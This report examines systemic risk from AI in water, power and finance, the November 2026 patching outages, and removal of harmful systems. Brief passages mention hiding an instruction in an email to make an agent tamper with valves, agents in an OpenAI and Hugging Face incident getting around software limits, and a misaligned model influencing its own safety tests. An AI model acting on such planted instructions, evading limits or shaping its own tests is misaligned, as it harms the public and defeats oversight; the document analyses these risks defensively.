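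When many systems use the same model, one fault can make them all fail at once. Suppose ten water companies each run an AI agent that has a 1% chance of failing badly in a heatwave. If the agents fail independently, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.4%. If all ten companies use one model with one hidden fault, there is a 1% chance that all ten fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but companies that fail together can't lend one another tankers and crews. If the harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the shared model causes about nine times as much expected harm.

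SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) covers a related warning from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that one attack on the chips, data centres and models behind AI could affect several industries at once. The ten companies might therefore share a weakness even if they bought different products.

Agents often inherit permissions that companies gave to people, as in the Kiro outage at Amazon, where an engineer's role had broader access than expected. An engineer at a water company may be able to change settings at all forty pumping stations but rarely adjusts more than two in a day. An agent using the same account might change all forty in a minute. An agent can also connect systems that used to be separate. If it reads customers' emails and adjusts valves, somebody could tamper with the valves by hiding an instruction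 in an email.

### Electricity and water

People have much less time to correct an AI agent's mistake on a power grid than in a water network, because the grid's supply and demand have to match from second to second. A water company may have hours of supply in its tanks, so the same mistake is usually easier to contain there. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that utilities already use AI to balance loads and detect unusual behaviour on the grid.

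The blackout of August 2003 shows how quickly a grid can fail even when no AI is involved. According to the official American and Canadian investigation, a software fault had disabled the alarms at an Ohio utility, so its operators didn't realise that their lines were failing. The trouble built up over about an hour, and then the final cascade cut power to about 50 million people in roughly seven minutes. A modern AI system monitoring the same grid might well have detected the failing lines, which is a strong reason not to remove AI from monitoring.

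AI agents that trade electricity could create new kinds of instability. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a future grid in which trading agents copy one another's behaviour or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. If thousands of household batteries all buy power when the price drops, they can create a sudden peak in demand. The scenarios are exploratory, so they show what might go wrong but not how likely it is.

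In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software, such as pumps and circuit breakers, that control physical processes. The agencies advise operators to check whether AI suits the task, keep people responsible for decisions, and plan for the AI to fail. They say large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. They also prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control system. The AI can then still warn that a pump is wearing out, but its errors can affect the pump only if a person acts on them.

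The guidance is voluntary, and companies may be moving faster than it assumes. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) says industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor it. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, points out that AI helps run power and communications networks but can't itself work without electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could disable the software that operators need to restore the grid. Backup generators help only until their fuel runs out. Kolasky's earlier article, *From Code to Concrete*, called for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI to check that the failure of one part can't bring down the rest.

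Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or change course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet, and say utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. This is a good argument for acting early, while utilities still have the old controls and experienced staff they would need to disconnect an agent. But Pendleton and colleagues want to make the use of AI more resilient rather than remove it. Their comparison supports that position too, since few utilities would now give up their internet connections altogether.

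### Finance

Financial markets are among the most tightly coupled systems people have built, so AI failures there can do more harm than Pendleton and colleagues suggest. They compare a bank, where a failure might mean an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where it could leave pipes dry.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes how it happened. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth. That raised trading volume, so the program sold faster.

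In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's safeguards then paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to rise. Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the selling program caused, and prosecutors later charged a London trader whose fake orders had added to the pressure. But the pause was long enough to break the loop, which suggests that even a very short delay can help when the participants are machines.

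Central banks worry that AI could make traders behave alike. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England warned that firms relying on similar models or data might take similar positions and sell at the same time. Its 2024 survey with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of financial firms used AI, but only 2% of uses made fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates the capable agents of 2026, so the 2% figure is a poor guide to current practice. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti et al., 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, also lists speed and the use of similar models as dangers. In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests.

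The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *AI financial crises* (2024) that AI may make markets calmer in ordinary times but crises faster and worse. When a bank's AI expects a panic, it will try to sell before other banks do, and it will decide much faster than a committee could. If the economists are right, a regulator who judges AI by years of calm trading will underestimate the risk.

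### Ways to loosen the connection

In the water company example, an agent runs the valves at forty pumping stations and sets the chlorine dose. The company can gradually loosen the agent's connection to these systems, but each step gives up some of what the agent does well.

The mildest step is to narrow the agent's permissions. The company might let it change settings at only five stations in any hour, and change the chlorine dose by at most 5% at a time. This would make little difference on most days, but the agent could no longer close every valve at once if somebody poisoned the reservoir. Ten increases of 5% would still raise the dose by 63%, so the company also needs to limit the total change per day.

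A stronger step is to let the agent advise but not act. The FAA uses SMART this way, and says that in its first trial the system helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and 80 gallons of fuel on each. The FAA is reporting on its own product, but its figures suggest that advice can keep much of the benefit. The company would need someone awake to act on the advice, and would respond more slowly to a burst main. If that person accepts every suggestion, the agent is effectively controlling the valves. A mistake can also spread widely if every site gets its advice from the same source.

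The company could instead let the agent act, but with a delay or an automatic halt. Valve changes might wait ten minutes so that an engineer can cancel them, or the agent might lose control when pressure leaves its usual range. A delay holds up good decisions along with bad ones, and doesn't help if nobody is watching. A halt meant to prevent a rush can even cause one. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for the day after a 7% fall. The rule ended trading early on two days, and many observers blamed it for encouraging investors to sell before trading stopped. Regulators suspended it within a week.

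Using separate suppliers limits how far one model's fault can spread. The company could run half its stations with one supplier's agent and half with another's, though this requires two contracts and more training. It achieves little if both agents use the same underlying model or data centre. Mixing products can also create faults that neither has alone. L3Harris blames the ground stop on such a mismatch between two types of router. The company should therefore give each supplier a separate part of the network, with valves between them that staff can close by hand.

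A manual mode lets a company keep running after it switches off an AI agent. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the utilities' control computers. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. A utility without manual switches, or without people who knew how to use them, would have taken longer. To keep this ability, a company has to pay for equipment and practice that seem useless in most years. Manual operation fails when staff forget how to do it or when the network becomes too large for them to run by hand.

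The strongest step is not to connect the agent to the equipment at all. The company then loses remote control, misses any faults the agent would have caught, and may be more exposed to attack. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, reports that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond, and it recommends AI-enabled defences. The group has an interest in selling these defences, but that doesn't mean the threat isn't real. Disconnection can also fail without anyone noticing, because staff reconnect equipment for convenience or carry files across on a memory stick. The Stuxnet worm probably reached Iran's isolated nuclear centrifuges on a memory stick.

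The company can weigh these losses with rough figures. Suppose direct control saves £100,000 a year by letting the agent prevent two £50,000 floods that a person acting on its advice would be too slow to stop. It also creates a risk that one fault spreads to all forty stations and costs £25 million. Direct control is then worth having only if the chance of that fault is below 0.4% a year, which nobody could establish from a few years of records. If the company limits the agent to five stations and the worst loss falls in proportion, to about £3.1 million, control is worth having at any chance below 3.2% a year. This limit may be enough, provided that faults can't pass between the groups of stations.

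These sums don't work for losses the company couldn't recover from, such as poisoning a town. The right safeguard also depends on how quickly harm arrives. Requiring a person's approval is useful for valves that take an hour to flood a street, but not for a grid that can fail in seconds, where only automatic protection or leaving the AI disconnected will work. Besides taking chlorine dosing away from the agent, the water company should limit and delay the agent's valve changes and send it sensor readings over a one-way link.

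### How far a misaligned system could reach

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Loose coupling limits what such a system can damage before people notice, though it doesn't correct the goals. An agent that can reach only one pumping station might flood a neighbourhood, while one that can also reach the power grid and the telephone network could disable the services people would need to respond.

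That protection is weaker if the same model runs in many places. Any unwanted goals the model learned in training would be in every copy, so each might misbehave when conditions change, even if the copies aren't connected. Narrow permissions limit what each copy can do, but not their combined effect. Using models from different suppliers helps more, though models trained on similar data by similar methods may have similar flaws.

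A capable system may also get around software limits, as the agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident did, so a physical gap is safer.

Besides helping to contain an AI system, loose coupling makes the system easier to switch off. A city that can supply water without AI can switch the AI off as soon as engineers suspect a problem. If doing so would leave a million people without water, officials will want much stronger proof first, and a misaligned system could do more harm while they wait for it. This is probably the best reason to keep a manual mode even where the AI has an excellent record.

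Kroll and colleagues object to treating AI as a source of disaster in itself and want to focus on particular systems and the organisations that run them. Loosening connections between systems also fits their approach, because it limits the damage from a technician's error as well as from a misaligned model's action. But it offers little protection against harm that doesn't spread through connected systems, such as a biological attack, though it may keep hospitals running afterwards.

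## Cutting spare time, staff and capacity

Cutting slack makes a system more fragile when what remains is enough only for an ordinary day. An organisation can cut for years and see nothing but savings, because the losses appear only when something goes wrong. AI encourages these cuts because it lets fewer people do the same work. It can also give those people far more work than before, as banks and software companies found in November 2026.

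Imagine a bank with six people who test software fixes before the bank installs them. Five could handle a normal week's work, but in a bad week the sixth takes the extra fixes so the others don't have to rush. The spare hours also give the team time to investigate why a server has slowed down and to keep an old payment system working in case the new one fails. A manager who counts only the fixes tested will conclude that the bank needs only five testers.

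### Why delays grow suddenly

In the simplest kind of queue, work arrives at random and one reviewer handles it in order. The average time from an item's arrival to its completion is

average time = 1/(m − a)

where m is the number of items the reviewer can handle in an hour and a is the number that arrive.

If the reviewer can handle 10 items an hour and 5 arrive, each item takes 12 minutes on average, including the wait. If 9 arrive, it takes an hour, and if 9.5 arrive, it takes two hours. At 10, the queue keeps growing. A manager who raises the load from 5 to 9 gets 80% more work for the same salary, but each item takes five times as long on average.

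The fragility test shows the same danger. At 8.5, 9 and 9.5 arrivals an hour, the average times are 40, 60 and 120 minutes, so H = (40 + 120)/2 − 60 = 20 minutes. If the reviewer had a fifth more capacity and could handle 12 an hour, the times would be about 17, 20 and 24 minutes. The usual delay would fall by two-thirds, and H would fall to about half a minute, removing nearly all of the fragility.

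Slack also determines how quickly a team recovers. If a bad morning leaves 40 extra items and a reviewer handles 10 an hour while 9 new ones arrive, the backlog shrinks by one an hour and takes 40 hours to clear. If only 5 arrive each hour, it takes 8 hours.

Real work tends to arrive in bunches, which makes delays longer than the formula predicts. People also hurry when a queue grows. A reviewer who needs six minutes per item but receives 12 items an hour can keep up by spending five minutes on each. The queue then looks healthy, but the reviewer misses errors because there is no slack.

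### Systems tuned to expected shocks

A system can have too little slack for rare shocks while having plenty for common ones. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle named this pattern highly optimized tolerance. In their best-known model, a forester tries to maximize the timber from land where sparks start fires. Firebreaks contain the fires but take up space. If the forester knows where sparks usually land, the best layout has many firebreaks there and few elsewhere. This layout yields more timber than a random one and loses little to ordinary fires, but a spark that lands where sparks are rare can burn a huge block of trees.

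The same thing can happen to the bank's emergency staff. Suppose the bank can train each of its four engineers for either attacks or faulty updates, and the harm from an incident is 1 divided by the number of engineers trained for it. If nine incidents in ten are attacks, the best plan is to train three engineers for attacks and one for updates. The average harm is then 0.9/3 + 0.1/1 = 0.4, against 0.5 if the bank trains two for each. If faulty updates later become nine incidents in ten, the average harm rises to about 0.93 under the three-to-one split but stays at 0.5 under the even split.

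Carlson and Doyle's forest is a model, and real organisations are rarely so well optimised. Their argument is also not a reason to reject all optimisation. Newman, Girvan and Farmer showed in 2002 that a designer who gives extra weight to large losses can make disastrous fires much rarer. The bank can do the same, but it first has to accept that its forecast of which incidents will occur may be wrong.

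### The outages of November 2026

Finding a serious software flaw used to take skill and patience. AI has made it quick, and the number of fixes, or patches, has jumped. According to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), the security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the October total at about 1,400, up from 170 the previous October. Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update, so companies that use its software don't have to test each fix separately, but a larger bundle has more ways to go wrong.

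Within a week in mid-November, Microsoft's email service failed, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble reaching their accounts, and the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified network and some Apple services went down. The nationwide ground stop happened the same week. The evidence for a common cause, which many people assumed, comes from sources of very different quality.

Officials said publicly that the outages had no single cause. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said patches sometimes cause short disruptions. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, went further and blamed the banking problems on AI-related security patching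 (Betz, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, 2026).

The most direct claim comes from three people familiar with private briefings, who told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's account, had not verified this. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who told the Sun that organisations were pushing through "more than the system was designed for".

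JPMorgan gave a narrower explanation, blaming an isolated software bug that affected its internal hardware systems. It said other banks had slowed only in transactions with its customers (Veiga, 2026, *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*). This leaves open whether a patch introduced the bug.

The claim that companies skipped full testing is also weaker than it sounds. It comes from Yuval Itzchakov, technology chief of a security company, who told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". He was describing a general practice, and his company sells security products. But *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, agrees that teams lack time to test every update fully.

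Rushed patching is therefore a plausible cause of the bank outages, but nobody has published the technical details needed to confirm it or rule it out. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

### What happened at Microsoft

The details Microsoft published are inconsistent with a rushed patch. IANS's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* (2026) reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, said the outage was "not linked to A.I." The defect came from a July update to the gateway servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's email service. Microsoft released the update in stages over several weeks and saw no problems for more than three months. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) explains that the company had run its load tests only on older,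 weaker hardware, which was less prone to the fault.

On 12 November, maintenance had taken some servers out of use and traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the email gateways when North American usage reached its daily peak. According to Microsoft's final report (2026), the company could normally have handled all three at once, but the defect made servers stop responding under that load.

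Microsoft's preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14%, although it attributed the loss to an unrelated issue rather than planned maintenance. Losing 14% of servers raises the load on each of the others by about 16%. As more servers failed, the system sent their traffic to those still working, which then failed too. In under two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive. If all the traffic had kept coming, each remaining server would have faced five times its usual load, which no affordable reserve could handle. Microsoft had built gaps between regions to contain such a failure, but a separate fault let it spread between them.

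The backlog then slowed the recovery. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said returning servers "were immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic", according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

Microsoft had spare servers and released in stages, but this was not enough. The spare servers had the same defect as the busy ones. The staged release would have caught a fault that appears under normal load, but this one appeared only under heavy load. A company that relies on staged release should therefore put each early group of servers under more load than it expects them to face, on the hardware that customers will use.

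### Why slower patching is not enough

Slowing down rushed patches has its own risk, because a known flaw stays open while a company tests the fix. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in the same week as the outages, Google said it had for the first time identified attackers whose AI found weaknesses and launched attacks with no person involved. British regulators warn that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack (*UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, Financial News, 2026). Smith says that patching at this pace leaves less time for testing, but he still urges people to install updates promptly (*Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*, Silverman, 2026).

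Regulators add to the pressure. In July the European Central Bank gave banks until 31 October to close AI-related security gaps. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) notes that the order covered JPMorgan's European unit. Nothing links the order to the outage two weeks after the deadline, but such deadlines are a reason a bank's security team can't let its queue grow.

Suppose installing a patch untested carries a 1% chance of an outage that would cost the bank £2 million, and a week of testing lowers this to 0.2%. Testing then saves the bank an average of £16,000. If a successful attack would cost £50 million, the bank should wait only if the chance of an attack through that flaw during the week is below 0.032%, or about one in 3,000. The chance may be that low for a payroll system with no internet connection, but it probably isn't for the bank's website.

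The bank can also decide which flaws to fix first. Researchers had disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, a security researcher told Reuters. That is about 1.4%, though AI may raise the share. Nobody can identify all the exploited flaws in advance, but a bank that treats every flaw as an emergency will have no time left for the real emergencies.

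The remaining slack has to come from something other than delay. Staged release provides some of it, because a patch that breaks 2% of the servers leaves the other 98% running. Keeping the old version ready lets staff undo a bad patch in minutes. Microsoft also has a programme to restore service worldwide within an hour of an outage, partly by using AI agents to diagnose faults, according to a memo seen by Reuters and cited by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软总裁史密斯警告：AI让漏洞发现更快，开发者仓促打补丁或引发更多宕机* (2026).

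Having fewer systems to patch is the remedy closest to via negativa. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames the coming wave of fixes on technical debt, the backlog of faults that builds up when organisations put short-term gains before resilience. A bank that deletes a program nobody uses never has to patch it again, and attackers can't break in through it. In the queue above, cutting arrivals by a fifth, from 9 an hour to 7.2, reduces the average time from an hour to 21 minutes. That is almost as good as hiring a fifth more capacity, and the bank pays for it once. Old systems that customers still depend on are much harder to retire.

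### Cutting trainee jobs

When AI can do the work of a junior employee, a firm can save money by not hiring one, but it loses the people who would have become its experts. Unlike the deskilling discussed earlier, which affects people who already have a skill, this prevents trainees from acquiring the skill at all.

The harm from cutting trainees takes years to appear. A bank that needs 60 senior engineers, each staying in the role for 20 years, has to replace three a year. If training one takes eight years and the bank stops hiring trainees for four years, it won't run short of senior engineers until eight years after the freeze begins. Over the next four years, it falls 12 short, a fifth of the total. It can hire from competitors only if they kept training people, and they have the same reason to let someone else pay for training.

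Some evidence suggests that AI is reducing such jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other work, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger, in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), found that firms adopting AI employed fewer juniors, mainly because they hired fewer, while senior employment did not fall. But Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found no significant effect on pay or hours in Denmark. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain part of the American fall, and all three studies predate the AI agents of 2026.

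AI can also help people learn. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped novices most. Some of the improvement lasted when the assistant was offline, which suggests the workers had learned. A bank that still hires novices could therefore use AI to train them faster.

A harder objection is that AI may be doing the senior engineers' work in eight years. AI is improving so quickly that this is quite possible, and a bank that trained as many people as before would then have wasted money. But the bank would need its experts most if the AI failed or nobody trusted it, and by then it would be too late to train them. It makes sense to train fewer people than before and choose them for the work the bank would have to do without AI.

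### Shortening safety tests before release

The time AI companies leave for testing a new model is also slack. On most releases, an extra month of testing finds nothing that would stop the launch, so it looks like a needless delay that helps competitors.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, down from months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

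Whether efficiency makes up for the lost time depends on how much faster the tests have become. If testers have a 3% chance of finding a particular danger on any day, they have a 19% chance of finding it in a week and an 84% chance in 60 days. To reach 84% in a week, they would need a 23% chance each day, nearly eight times as high. Automation might achieve that for dangers that developers already know how to test for, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought of.

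Anthropic described similar pressure in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Because time was short, the company had used the model to debug the software that tested it, and it acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested early versions less than two weeks before the release. Because the model so often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's goals without substantial further experiments.

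These cases show that testers sometimes ran out of time with questions still unanswered. They don't show that either company released a dangerous model, and the *Financial Times* relied on unnamed sources. Rushed testing matters more for catastrophic risk than a bank's rushed patch because some mistakes at this stage are permanent. A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, though it can withdraw one that it runs on its own computers. Testing just before public release also comes too late for dangers inside the company, where staff may have used the model for weeks. Testing time is therefore most worth protecting before a model gets wide access to the company's own systems.

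### When AI creates slack

AI doesn't have to reduce slack. If AI saves a hospital reading time, as it did in the Swedish screening trial, the hospital could keep its staff and use the time to see urgent patients sooner, with some held in reserve for a week when three radiologists are ill.

An AI agent could similarly test patches on a copy of the bank's network overnight. In the queue formula, this raises m, but AI that finds flaws also raises a, and the delay depends on the difference between them. For now, a seems to be rising faster. Arun Sundararajan, who studies technology at New York University, told ABC News that detection has become dramatically better but correction has not sped up equally. Forlini reports that Steinhauer hopes discoveries will peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. If that happens, AI will eventually leave security teams with less to do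 than before.

Some of this slack may disappear when people need it, because AI is a good reserve only against failures that leave it available. Microsoft's outage also took down Copilot, the AI assistant that some of its customers might have used to work around the failure. Renting extra AI capacity in an emergency works if one bank needs it, but not if every bank needs the same model at the same time.

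### Choosing which slack to keep

No organisation can keep spare capacity everywhere, and much apparent waste really is waste. Manufacturers who follow Toyota's lean methods cut their stocks deliberately, because a large store of parts can hide a faulty machine for weeks. Toyota stayed lean on parts it could reorder quickly, but after the 2011 earthquake interrupted its supplies, it had suppliers hold two to six months' worth of the computer chips that take longest to replace. When chips ran short worldwide in early 2021, Toyota kept building cars while competitors stopped, although it had to cut production later that year.

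By the same reasoning, the bank needs few idle servers, because it can rent more within hours if its supplier has them to spare. Contractors take longer to find. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, as Forlini reports. Contractors suit a temporary surge in work, but they don't know the bank's oldest systems, and training someone in those systems takes years. So the bank should give priority to keeping the staff who know them, even if those staff look underused.

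The bank can estimate how much a reserve must reduce risk to pay for itself. A spare tester who costs £80,000 a year is worth keeping if that tester lowers the yearly chance of a £4 million outage by at least two percentage points. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but managers can usually judge whether a two-point reduction is realistic. For losses the bank couldn't survive, it should compare the chance of ruin with and without the reserve.

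A drill is the best way to tell useful slack from waste. The bank can send its testers twice the usual number of fixes for a day, include a few known faults, and see whether the spare tester catches any. After a trial on a copy of the system, it can also switch off a tenth of its servers at a busy hour and see whether the rest can handle the load. If the spare staff or servers make no difference, the bank should retrain, move or cut them. A backup server with the same defect as the main one fails this test, as does a tester whose free hours managers have filled with meetings.

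A reserve that the bank hasn't used for a year may still be useful, because the year may have been quiet. Before cutting it, the bank should name the shock it was meant for and find out whether anything else would absorb that shock. If so, the bank can save money by cutting the reserve, but it should cut a little at a time, starting with whatever it could replace within a week, and repeat the drill after each cut.

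## Carrying out a removal and making it last

Organisations can usually stop using a harmful AI system if little other work depends on it and somebody can still do the job without it. Governments have cancelled dozens of automated systems, and some firms have brought back people they tried to replace. But many removals came only after years of harm, and some didn't last.

### The record of abandoned algorithms

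In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Just over half were in policing and law, and others were used to detect benefit fraud or identify children at risk. Public bodies stopped three during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans or pauses, many on facial recognition. Excluding those 18, public bodies had already put about seven in ten of the systems into use before stopping them.

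Officials' doubts about whether a system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions to stop using a system, more than any other cause. Criticism from civil society groups contributed to 26, press investigations to 24 and legal action to 19, often in combination. This suggests that critics should check both whether a system works and whether it is fair. But the list contains only systems that somebody stopped, so it can't show which arguments usually succeed.

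Stopping a system can take a long time even when its harm is plain. Through its "robodebt" scheme, the Australian government wrongly told thousands of people that they had been overpaid benefits, and left them to prove otherwise. The scheme ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers failed campaigns as well as successful ones. Of the 40 algorithms it studied that critics wanted abandoned, 24 had been dropped in at least one place. Typically, somebody discovers the system or its harm, critics gather and publicise evidence, and the owner responds, then decides whether to repair or abandon the system. Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Oregon's human services department dropped a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press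 story about it.

Johnson and colleagues found that removing an algorithm through the courts took far longer than passing new rules to ban a specific kind of algorithm. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people spent 2,000 hours on a case, and more than $40,000 on experts, before the state settled over an algorithm that had cut their clients' home care.

They also found that a stand-alone product such as a chatbot was easier to drop than a system that other work relied on. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to scramble to train human assessors. Dropping a chatbot doesn't restore what it replaced, however. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the US took down a chatbot that had given harmful advice, but it still closed its helpline, whose staff it had already dismissed.

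Neither study gives a success rate. Both relied heavily on public information, so they missed systems that organisations dropped quietly. Johnson and colleagues also chose well-documented cases. Both studies predate today's AI agents, which may be tied into far more of an organisation's work than a scoring tool is.

Some abandoned systems came back. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction program PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another police technology company later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and, as of 2024, still maintained versions of the algorithms. Most owners of abandoned systems also left old decisions in place, including those that had wrongly turned people down.

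### What medicine knows about stopping

Medicine has better evidence on removal because researchers can randomly assign some patients to stop a treatment and compare them with patients who continue. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in a leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than, and sometimes worse than, an earlier or simpler alternative. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, so we can't assume that 40% of all medical practices would fail the same test.

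Doctors don't always stop using a treatment when the evidence turns against it. In 2001, a trial suggested that keeping blood sugar very low saved lives in intensive care. In 2009, a larger trial found that this practice increased deaths. Niven and colleagues (2015) examined records from 113 American intensive care units and found that the practice spread slowly after the first trial and barely declined after the second.

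Deprescribing, the planned withdrawal of drugs that may no longer help a patient, can work with modest support. In the Canadian EMPOWER trial, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2014) gave older people who had long taken sedatives a booklet on the risks, with a schedule for gradually reducing the dose. Six months later, 27% had stopped, compared with 5% of those who hadn't received the booklet. In the British OPTIMISE trial, Sheppard and colleagues (2020) withdrew one blood pressure drug from patients aged 80 or over who were taking at least two. After 12 weeks, 86% still had acceptable blood pressure, compared with 88% of those who continued their usual treatment. But about a third of the patients assigned to stop a drug had gone back to their earlier treatment.

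Other withdrawals did harm because many patients who seemed cured still needed their drugs. Lewis and colleagues (2021) studied 478 British patients on long-term antidepressants who felt well enough to consider stopping. Within a year, 56% of those who stopped relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued. In the TRED-HF trial, Halliday and colleagues (2019) studied 51 people whose hearts had recovered from a disease of the heart muscle. Eleven of the 25 who stopped their drugs relapsed within six months, compared with none of the 26 who continued.

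A human reviewer or AI alarm that seems unnecessary may be preventing accidents. The only way to find out is to remove it under observation, with a way to put it back. Doctors can do this more easily than firms, because a patient can restart a drug the next day but a company can't instantly rehire an engineer who has moved away.

### Firms that brought people back

Early in 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach one. But Klarna kept the assistant, and later that year estimated that it was doing the work of 853 agents. The company had restored access to a person for customers the AI couldn't help, which costs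 much less than restoring the old department.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts more fully. In July 2025 it announced 45 cuts after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and that managers were answering phones, and it took the bank to the workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had misjudged whether it needed the jobs, and let the staff keep them. It could reverse the cuts within weeks because it still had people who knew the work.

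In 2026 Amazon reportedly went further and required senior engineers to sign off on some AI-assisted changes, though it denies adding such a rule.

These cases show that a firm can correct itself when it learns of the harm quickly, as it does when customers complain about poor service. But a bank that dismisses the people who test its security patches may hear no complaints for years. We also can't infer from these cases how often replacing people fails, because a firm that replaces its staff successfully has no reversal to report.

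### Waymo's freeway pause

In November 2026, California stopped one dangerous use of an AI system and allowed its other uses to continue. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had begun offering freeway trips in the state a year earlier. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another car appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

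Nobody had been hurt. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The removal was easy because little depended on freeway driving. Waymo had allowed it in only five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and the cars could take slower roads. The pause immediately reduced freeway road crews' exposure, but the hazard remained because the software still misjudged closures.

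After Waymo's cars entered construction zones in May, the company paused freeway rides for two months, recalled nearly 4,000 cars and updated their software (KFBK News Radio, *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix*, 2026). It brought the rides back gradually from late July, but the cars entered construction zones again. Waymo then made a second attempt, recalling 4,488 cars over 11 entries into closed lanes, and still had no final fix in late November (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

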